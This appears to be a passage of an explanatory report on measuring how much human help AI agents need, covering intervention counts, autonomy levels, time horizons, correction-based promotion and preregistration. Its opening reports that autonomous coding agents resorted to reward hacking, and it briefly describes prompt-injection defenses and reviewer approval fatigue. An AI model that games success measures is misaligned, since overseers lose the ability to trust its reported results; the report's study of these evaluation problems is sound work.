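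Claude Code and Codex first worked fully autonomously, and both failed. They also resorted to reward hacking, satisfying the measure of success without doing what it was supposed to measure. Claude Code succeeded in a version with human guidance, where its network solved multi-step computations that had not appeared in the network's training.

The guided success shows that the task was possible and that Claude Code could do much of the work. The autonomous agents therefore probably lacked something the person provided, perhaps a better approach or a refusal to accept a hacked solution. The message log would help show which it was. The refusal would be easier to automate, because a stricter test could reject the same shortcuts but would not give the agent a better approach.

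A few runs cannot show how much the guidance helped. If two autonomous runs and one guided run each had a 50% chance of success whether or not anyone helped, both autonomous runs would fail and the guided one would succeed one time in eight by chance. A guide who has seen earlier attempts fail also knows which mistakes to prevent, so part of the benefit may come from those extra attempts. Several fresh runs in each condition, with the same budget, would give a much better estimate.

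### Repeating a project with a frozen setup

A team can also test how far its success generalises by freezing the setup, including the rules for human involvement, and trying new problems. It would choose the problems before the first run and report every success and failure. If the agent solved all of five new problems, its success rate on problems of that kind would be at least 55%, with 95% confidence. Solving ten out of ten would raise this lower bound to 74%. On very hard problems, solving three out of ten might be remarkable, and the lower bound would be 9%.

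Something like this has begun in mathematics. First Proof is a set of ten research questions whose authors had found the answers but not published them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* calls these attempts a "chaotic sprint" in which human prompting broke the rules. OpenAI later developed a simple prompting strategy that generates proofs automatically. Because its staff had already worked on the original ten questions, these are now validation tasks. Testing the strategy on a new set of unpublished questions would show whether it works without the staff.

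Problems that another AI has just solved are less suitable. According to eWeek, Alpöge said that the public version of Claude Fable reproduced about half of OpenAI's ten August results within 24 hours, working autonomously with a generic prompt and no internet access. This is good evidence that those problems did not require much guidance. But the sample included only problems OpenAI had already solved, so the success rate is a poor guide to how often Claude would solve a problem that everyone has so far failed to solve.

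The team also has to decide whether the guide takes part in the repeat. If Alpöge guided Claude through ten new number theory problems, the result would measure their joint performance, whereas if Claude attempted them alone, it would measure Claude with whatever guidance the setup retained. A third condition, with a different mathematician as the guide, would show how much the result depends on having someone as knowledgeable as Alpöge.

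Repeats are most practical for software. At the original prices, ten more projects like vinext would cost about $11,000 in model fees, and ten more compilers about $200,000. If half of the new projects had extensive public tests and half did not, the results could show how much an agent depends on the tests. Few problems as hard as the Riemann hypothesis are left to try. A repeat on easier problems could show how well Claude does number theory without a guide, but only the record of the original work can show who contributed what to that proof.

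## Measuring and reporting how much the human did

A record of who did what is the best evidence about a single project, but two long records are hard to compare. Evaluators therefore try to measure the human's share of the work in numbers, though each of the usual measures leaves something out.

| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per task | How often a person stepped in | How long each intervention took and how much it mattered |
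| Human minutes | How much labor the agent needed | How much expertise the person needed |
| Share of decisions that need a person | How far the work depends on required approvals | Advice that a person volunteers |
| Success at a fixed level of help | How the success rate changes as people help more | The difference between a trivial intervention and a crucial one |

None of them covers retained guidance.

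### Interventions and minutes

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a collection of metrics and benchmarks, gives formulas for the share of tasks in which a supervisor had to intervene and for the number of interventions per step. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks in 200 steps, and its supervisor intervenes five times, always on the same task. The supervisor has then intervened in 10% of tasks and 0.025 times per step. If another version of the agent takes 400 steps on the same tasks and needs the same five interventions, its rate per step is half as high, although the supervisor did just as much.

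The count also depends on what the evaluator treats as an intervention. Gomez, Bittner and colleagues (2026) used a strict definition in *HERA*, which describes an agent that runs electrical measurements on devices made of atomically thin materials. Once the operator has let the agent work alone, every message from the operator counts, however minor, unless it only repeats one that an outage interrupted. In a trial with two graphene devices, the operator intervened once before the agent reached its conclusions. The agent had stopped because of a growing leakage current, and it waited 11.4 hours for the operator to decide that the current was acceptable. Waiting for a single intervention can therefore delay the work by about half a day, even if the reply takes a minute to write.

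*The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) also found low agreement among several people about when an agent needed an intervention. And an interruption doesn't always mean that the agent was failing. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by reason. In 32% of them, users supplied missing context or corrections. In another 7%, users already had enough help to carry on by themselves, and in 5% they had changed their requirements.

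Intervention counts are more trustworthy when similar people supervise two versions of the same agent. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that helps coding agents recover from their own misbehavior. In a live experiment, engineers whose agents had this system made 4.2% fewer interventions per session than engineers without it. A test with a few dozen tasks would not detect an effect that small.

An agent that needs fewer interventions can still take up more of people's time. In a January 2026 note, a main author of METR's time horizon paper warns that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer. For example, ten interventions of 3 minutes take 30 minutes, while five of 8 minutes take 40 minutes. To measure human work properly, an evaluator has to track the time people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking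 output and doing parts of the task themselves, perhaps using screen recordings.

Setup time needs its own entry. *MatHarness* (2026), which describes an agent for research on materials, splits human interventions into two parts:

H = H_cap + H_run.

H_cap is the human effort spent on corrections that people make once and store as reusable skills or instructions, and H_run is the effort spent helping with each new run. Over n runs, the average human effort per run is H_cap/n + H_run. The CRUX researchers spent eight hours (480 minutes) setting up the agent that published an iPhone app. If each app also needed 20 minutes of help, a single app would take 500 minutes, but a hundred apps would take about 25 minutes each.

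*MatHarness* treats H_run as the true measure of an agent's autonomy. That is reasonable for someone who will run the agent hundreds of times on similar problems. But a correction belongs in H_cap only if the problem does not come back, which people can check only in later runs. Some of the stored corrections also contain scientific judgment, such as how large a change in a calculated energy should prompt a check for a rearranged atomic structure. A claim about what the agent discovered by itself should account for this help, even if people rarely have to repeat it.

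### Decisions that need a person

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, a review of agents for chemistry, propose the mandatory human-intervention rate:

R_H = N_gate / N_decision.

N_decision is the number of consequential decisions in the workflow. N_gate is the number of mandatory gates, points where the ordinary work cannot continue until a person acts. For example, it is a gate if a person must verify a protocol before a laboratory robot carries it out. Monitoring, inspecting the results afterward, pressing an emergency stop and setting the initial constraints do not count as gates if the agent could have continued without them. R_H is N_gate divided by N_decision, so an agent with 6 gates among 20 decisions has an R_H of 30%.

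The denominator is easy to inflate. If the evaluator divides the same work into 60 smaller decisions, R_H falls to 10%. Evaluators should therefore list the decisions before the run and use the same list for every agent they compare.

A more serious problem is that R_H leaves out optional advice, which can matter more than any gate. Gomez and colleagues saw this when they asked HERA to look for superconductivity, the complete loss of electrical resistance, in a device they knew was superconducting. In one early session, the operator had to start every measurement the agent wrote. The agent searched only part of the range of settings it could reach and concluded that the device did not superconduct. After the operator pointed out that it had not exhausted the range, the agent extended its search and found the superconductivity. The operator's message was optional, unlike the mandatory gates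 at the start of each measurement, because the session could have ended without it, with the wrong answer.

The researchers first added the expected location of the superconducting region to the instructions, and later a suggestion to cover the whole range before concluding that something is absent. With both changes, the agent found and characterized the superconductor autonomously. However, these sessions used the same device, and the researchers had told the agent roughly where to look, so they are weak evidence of how much help it would need with a material nobody had measured.

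### Success with limited help

An evaluator can also fix the amount of help and ask how often the agent succeeds. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, define the task completion rate under at most k interventions as

TCR@k = (tasks completed with no more than k interventions each) / (all tasks).

TCR@0 is the success rate without help, and TCR@∞ is the success rate with unlimited help. If two agents each complete 80% of their tasks, one alone and the other with ten interventions per task, their TCR@0 is 80% and 0% respectively, but their TCR@10 is 80% for both. A graph of TCR@k against k shows how success changes with the amount of help allowed, so nobody has to decide how many points to deduct for each intervention.

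Kolluri and colleagues study defenses against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page to hijack an agent. Their defense lets the agent act alone when an action complies with a security policy and otherwise asks a person to approve it. They point out that earlier papers compared protected agents that had no human approvals (TCR@0) with unprotected agents that effectively had unlimited approvals (TCR@∞). This made the protection seem to reduce task completion more than it did.

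The number of interventions depends on how the developer designs the requests. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the agent might ask for approval ten times. Kolluri and colleagues' agent can instead ask the user once whether to trust the email, then complete all ten items. This saves nine interruptions without making the agent any better at to-do lists. The researchers took these measurements without human participants. They counted the actions that would have needed approval and assumed a person would agree, so their results cover permission but not advice.

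They also report the total number of interventions on completed tasks. This total is hard to interpret without a success rate, because an agent that completes no tasks has a total of zero.

### One hint against twenty approvals

Suppose two companies each test an agent by asking it why March revenue fell. Agent A asks permission before each of 20 database queries, and an analyst clicks "yes" every time. Agent B needs no permission, but halfway through, an analyst tells it that the finance team recorded February's refunds in March. Each run involves 25 consequential decisions, and each company repeats the test many times. The figures are invented.

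| | Agent A, 20 approvals | Agent B, one hint |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per run | 20 | 1 |
| Human time | 2 minutes | 30 seconds |
| R_H | 80% | 0% |
| Success with at most one intervention | 0% | 80% |
| Success with this help | 70% | 80% |
| Success when software clicks "yes" and nobody gives hints | 70% | 10% |

The first four rows all make B look more autonomous. The last row reverses the ranking, because A loses nothing without its analyst and B loses 70 percentage points. A's approvals contributed nothing to the answer, but they may still be worth having as a safeguard, since the analyst could have refused a dangerous query.

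An evaluator can measure what a message contributed by restoring the run to the moment before it and letting the agent continue several times without it. Gomez and colleagues used a similar method to study retained guidance. They gave six models the record of an earlier session up to the point where the agent had designed its main measurement, and asked them to design that measurement again. Some attempts had the laboratory's full collection of written methods and references, while others had only its software tools. Every model produced better designs on average with the full collection, and the median planned measuring time fell from 5.5 hours to 4.4.

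These replays needed no laboratory time, so the researchers could run 300 of them, and 239 ended in a design they could score. But a replay tests only one decision, not the conclusion of the whole project. Replays are also impossible when the environment cannot be restored to an earlier state, as with an app that Apple has already reviewed.

### Assisted evaluation

Feng and colleagues propose finding the least user involvement an agent needs to succeed. They describe five levels of autonomy, based on the user's role. The success rates below are invented and continue the example of the sales agent that scored 58% alone.

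| Level | User's role | What the user does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off | 58% |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off on important actions and removes obstacles, for instance by supplying a password | 64% |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction, but does not take over | 81% |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over its work | 93% |
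| 1 | Operator | Leads the work and calls on the agent for help | 97% |

The procedure, which they call an assisted evaluation, has three steps:

1. Choose a success threshold T and run the agent without any help. If it reaches T, it is at level 5.
2. Otherwise, let a standby user act as an approver, then as a consultant, and so on, until the agent reaches T. The user logs every contribution.
3. Assign a level from the log of the successful round.

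With a threshold of 80%, the sales agent fails without help, fails again with an approver, and passes with a consultant, so it is at level 3. Identifying a level 1 agent this way takes five rounds. To save time, Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects, then trying less help if the agent passes and more if it fails.

The result depends heavily on T. The same sales agent would be at level 4 if T were 60% and at level 2 if T were 90%. The result also depends on chance, since an agent whose true success rate with a consultant was 76% would still reach 80% on 100 tasks about one time in five. Publishing the success rate for every round lets readers apply their own threshold and see how close the result was.

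The success rate depends on the supervisor's skill as well as the agent's. An analyst who knows the database might raise it to 81% as a consultant, while a new employee might raise it only to 70%, which would move the agent down to level 2. Evaluators could use several supervisors, give them written rules about what they may say, and report the results for each. They should also measure how well the supervisors do without the agent, because at level 1 a skilled operator could solve every task alone, so even a useless agent would pass.

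If each round uses the same tasks, the supervisor will know by the third round where the agent tends to fail. New tasks each round would prevent this, but five rounds of 100 would take 500 tasks.

The procedure is also in tension with Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is a design decision. A very capable agent built to wait for approval would fail the unassisted round because nobody answers, so its level would reflect its design. A weak agent built to work alone would also fail that round, but for lack of ability. Feng and colleagues define a level 5 agent as having no means of receiving input, so the evaluator would have to modify it before anyone could help in the later rounds. The level therefore describes an agent, a supervisor and a threshold together.

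Feng and colleagues sketch the procedure but do not report trying it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) did apply the levels to 30 products, and found that one product can span several levels. An ordinary chat may be at level 1 while the same product's "deep research" mode is at levels 3 to 5. An evaluator should therefore assign a level to each mode and kind of task rather than to the whole product.

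### Why a time horizon does not measure independence

A model's time horizon is based on how long a human expert would need for a task. A five-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work for five hours without help, which METR's note lists first among the misinterpretations of its work. Models usually finish much faster than the expert would, but the agent's running time does not affect the credit it gets. An agent that finishes a five-hour task in 20 minutes still gets credit for a five-hour task.

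The two quantities can differ widely. METR estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, the median turn, from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes. Users interrupt the agent and often give it small jobs, so these shorter times don't show that the model fell short of METR's estimate.

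Running time is an imperfect measure of independence too. A faster version of the same model takes shorter turns even though it needs no more help. An agent can also run longer because it is stuck.

METR's tasks include no back-and-forth with a person, so they cannot show how much feedback an agent would need in a real job. The note gives the example of a future model with a three-year time horizon. We could not tell from that figure whether the model could do a three-year project entirely alone or would need the feedback a manager gives a human employee.

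The horizon is also measured at a success rate of only 50%, which is another reason not to treat it as a limit for delegation. Some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially when mistakes are serious and hard to spot. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves.

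### Granting autonomy as corrections fall

Counting corrections can also help decide how much freedom an agent should have. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose a system that sets an agent's freedom separately for each skill. For a new skill, the agent first observes people. It then writes drafts that a supervisor reviews in full, later makes proposals that need approval before they take effect, and finally acts alone while software monitors it.

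The system divides the agent's outputs into windows of equal size. The correction rate ρ is the share of outputs in a window that a person had to correct. Leaving the observation stage requires only a person's authorization. Every later promotion requires all of the following:

1. The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
2. The correction rate is no higher than a fixed limit.
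3. If the organization has a validated way to score quality automatically, a large enough share of the outputs passes it.
4. A person explicitly authorizes the promotion.

Suppose each window contains 50 invoices, the limit is 10%, and the supervisor corrects 12, 9, 6 and then 4 invoices in four successive windows. The correction rate falls from 24% to 8%, so the agent meets the first two conditions. If there is no automatic score, a manager can then promote the agent.

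The system demotes the agent without a human decision when its correction rate exceeds a second limit or its inputs look too unfamiliar. To regain autonomy, the agent must meet all the conditions again and receive a new authorization. It is sensible to make demotion easier than promotion, because a needless demotion usually leads to some extra review, while a needless promotion can let errors through.

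The agent also learns from the corrections in two phases. At first, the system stores each correction as a pair of outputs, one preferred and one rejected, and retrieves relevant pairs to guide later work. This takes effect within hours, and a developer can undo it by deleting the pairs. Once there are enough corrections, the developer can train the model's weights on them and check that the new version has not become worse. Weber and Taneja leave open how many corrections are enough.

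The first condition for promotion requires a falling correction rate, so it would permanently block a skill that needs no corrections from the start. A developer could fix this by also accepting a rate that has stayed very low over several windows.

The correction rate also falls when the reviewer stops paying attention, which is a harder problem that Weber and Taneja acknowledge. Suppose an agent makes mistakes in 20% of its outputs throughout. At first the reviewer catches 90% of them, so the correction rate is 18%. After weeks of routine approvals, the reviewer catches only 30%, and the rate falls to 6%. The agent now meets both numerical conditions without having improved. Demotion fails in the same way. If the agent's error rate doubled to 40%, this reviewer would correct only 12% of its outputs. After promotion to the final stage, people look only at exceptions, so they would probably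 correct even fewer.

There are good reasons to expect this. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review research on "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve, and on people's tendency to accept automated suggestions even when they are wrong. They argue that long use of automation also weakens the skills that reviewers need. If so, an agent could be allowed to work without human help partly because working with it had made its supervisor worse at reviewing its work.

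Weber and Taneja recommend periodic seeded checks, in which someone plants known errors for the reviewer to catch. If the reviewer catches 6 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 30%. Dividing the 6% correction rate by 0.30 gives an estimated error rate of 20%, which matches the true rate in this example. The estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. It also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones and that the reviewer never "corrects" a good output.

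*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends similar tests with harmless but incorrect proposals, which the system blocks before they take effect. It also suggests recording how long reviewers take to approve proposals and how often they edit or reject them. If a reviewer approves 50 contracts in two minutes, the agent is in practice working alone, even if company policy requires human review.

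Weber and Taneja have not tested the system for promoting and demoting agents. Their pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, with one language model writing the answers and another grading them. The average grade rose from 0.717 to 0.957 out of 1 when the system drew on a structured account of an expert's methods instead of only searching the expert's documents. In another test, requests on new topics lowered the average to 0.930, and changing the method brought it back to 0.957. The pilot tested how well the system scores and adjusts its answers, but did not measure whether a falling correction rate predicts good work without supervision. A trial could promote some skills based on their falling correction rates and others after a fixed period, then have independent experts grade the unsupervised work of both groups.

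### A reporting form

A developer can record the necessary information on one form, and should complete part of it before the test. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a protocol for AI evaluations in six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. After the third phase, the evaluators preregister their plan in a repository that records the date. They can still depart from the plan, but they explain every departure in a report that they publish or file at the end. The protocol also suggests naming the validation and test sets in advance.

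Based on their CRUX experiment, Kapoor and colleagues also recommend that evaluators state exactly what they are measuring, do dry runs, report the cost, release the logs, and document when, why and how people stepped in. The following form combines both sets of advice, with invented entries for the sales agent.

| Item | When to complete it | Entry for the sales agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Before the test | Answers new questions about the company's sales records without help |
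| Help allowed | Before the test | Staff may restart servers and approve logins, but not discuss a task |
| Task splits | Before the test | 200 questions, split at random into 100 for validation and 100 for the test |
| Versions tried | Before the test | 14 compared on the validation set, one chosen for the test |
| Human preparation | Before the test | 9 hours of setup, 60 hours of guidance |
| Interventions | During the test | Three: two server restarts and one login approval, 12 minutes in total |
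| Reruns and exclusions | During the test | Two tasks rerun after server failures, none excluded |
| Scores | After the test | 58% alone on the test set, 85% with live help on the validation set |
| Cost | After the test | $90 in model fees for the test |
| Logs | After the test | Every run, including the failed ones, available to an outside reviewer |
| Changes to the plan | After the test | None |

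The gap between the two scores is not the value of live help, because they come from different tasks and different stages of development.

A count of human interventions would be hard to interpret without details. For each intervention, the log should record the time, the person's exact words or action, the reason, how many minutes it took, whether the agent asked for help or the person volunteered it, and whether the run could have continued without it. Saving a copy of the agent's state at that moment would make it possible to replay the run from there.

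Gomez and colleagues' trial with the two graphene devices followed many of these practices. They froze the agent, wrote down in advance how they would judge its conclusions, and committed to publishing every session. They also hid the expert's answer from the operator, so the operator couldn't steer the agent toward it, even by accident. The agent's conclusions matched the expert's on both devices. But the expert had helped write the agent's instructions and later graded its reasoning, so the agreement may partly reflect what the expert had taught it. An expert from another laboratory would have provided a more independent check.

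Carro and colleagues illustrate their protocol with six cases, but five are existing studies and the sixth is hypothetical. The main evidence for preregistration comes from fields such as medicine and psychology, where it tends to reduce false positives. Preregistration may be easier to evade with AI agents, because a test can take an afternoon. A company could run the test privately and register the plan only if it liked the result. Carro and colleagues suggest that a reviewer or oversight body can discourage this by requiring small changes to the plan before the test begins. A company that had already finished the test would then have to run it again.
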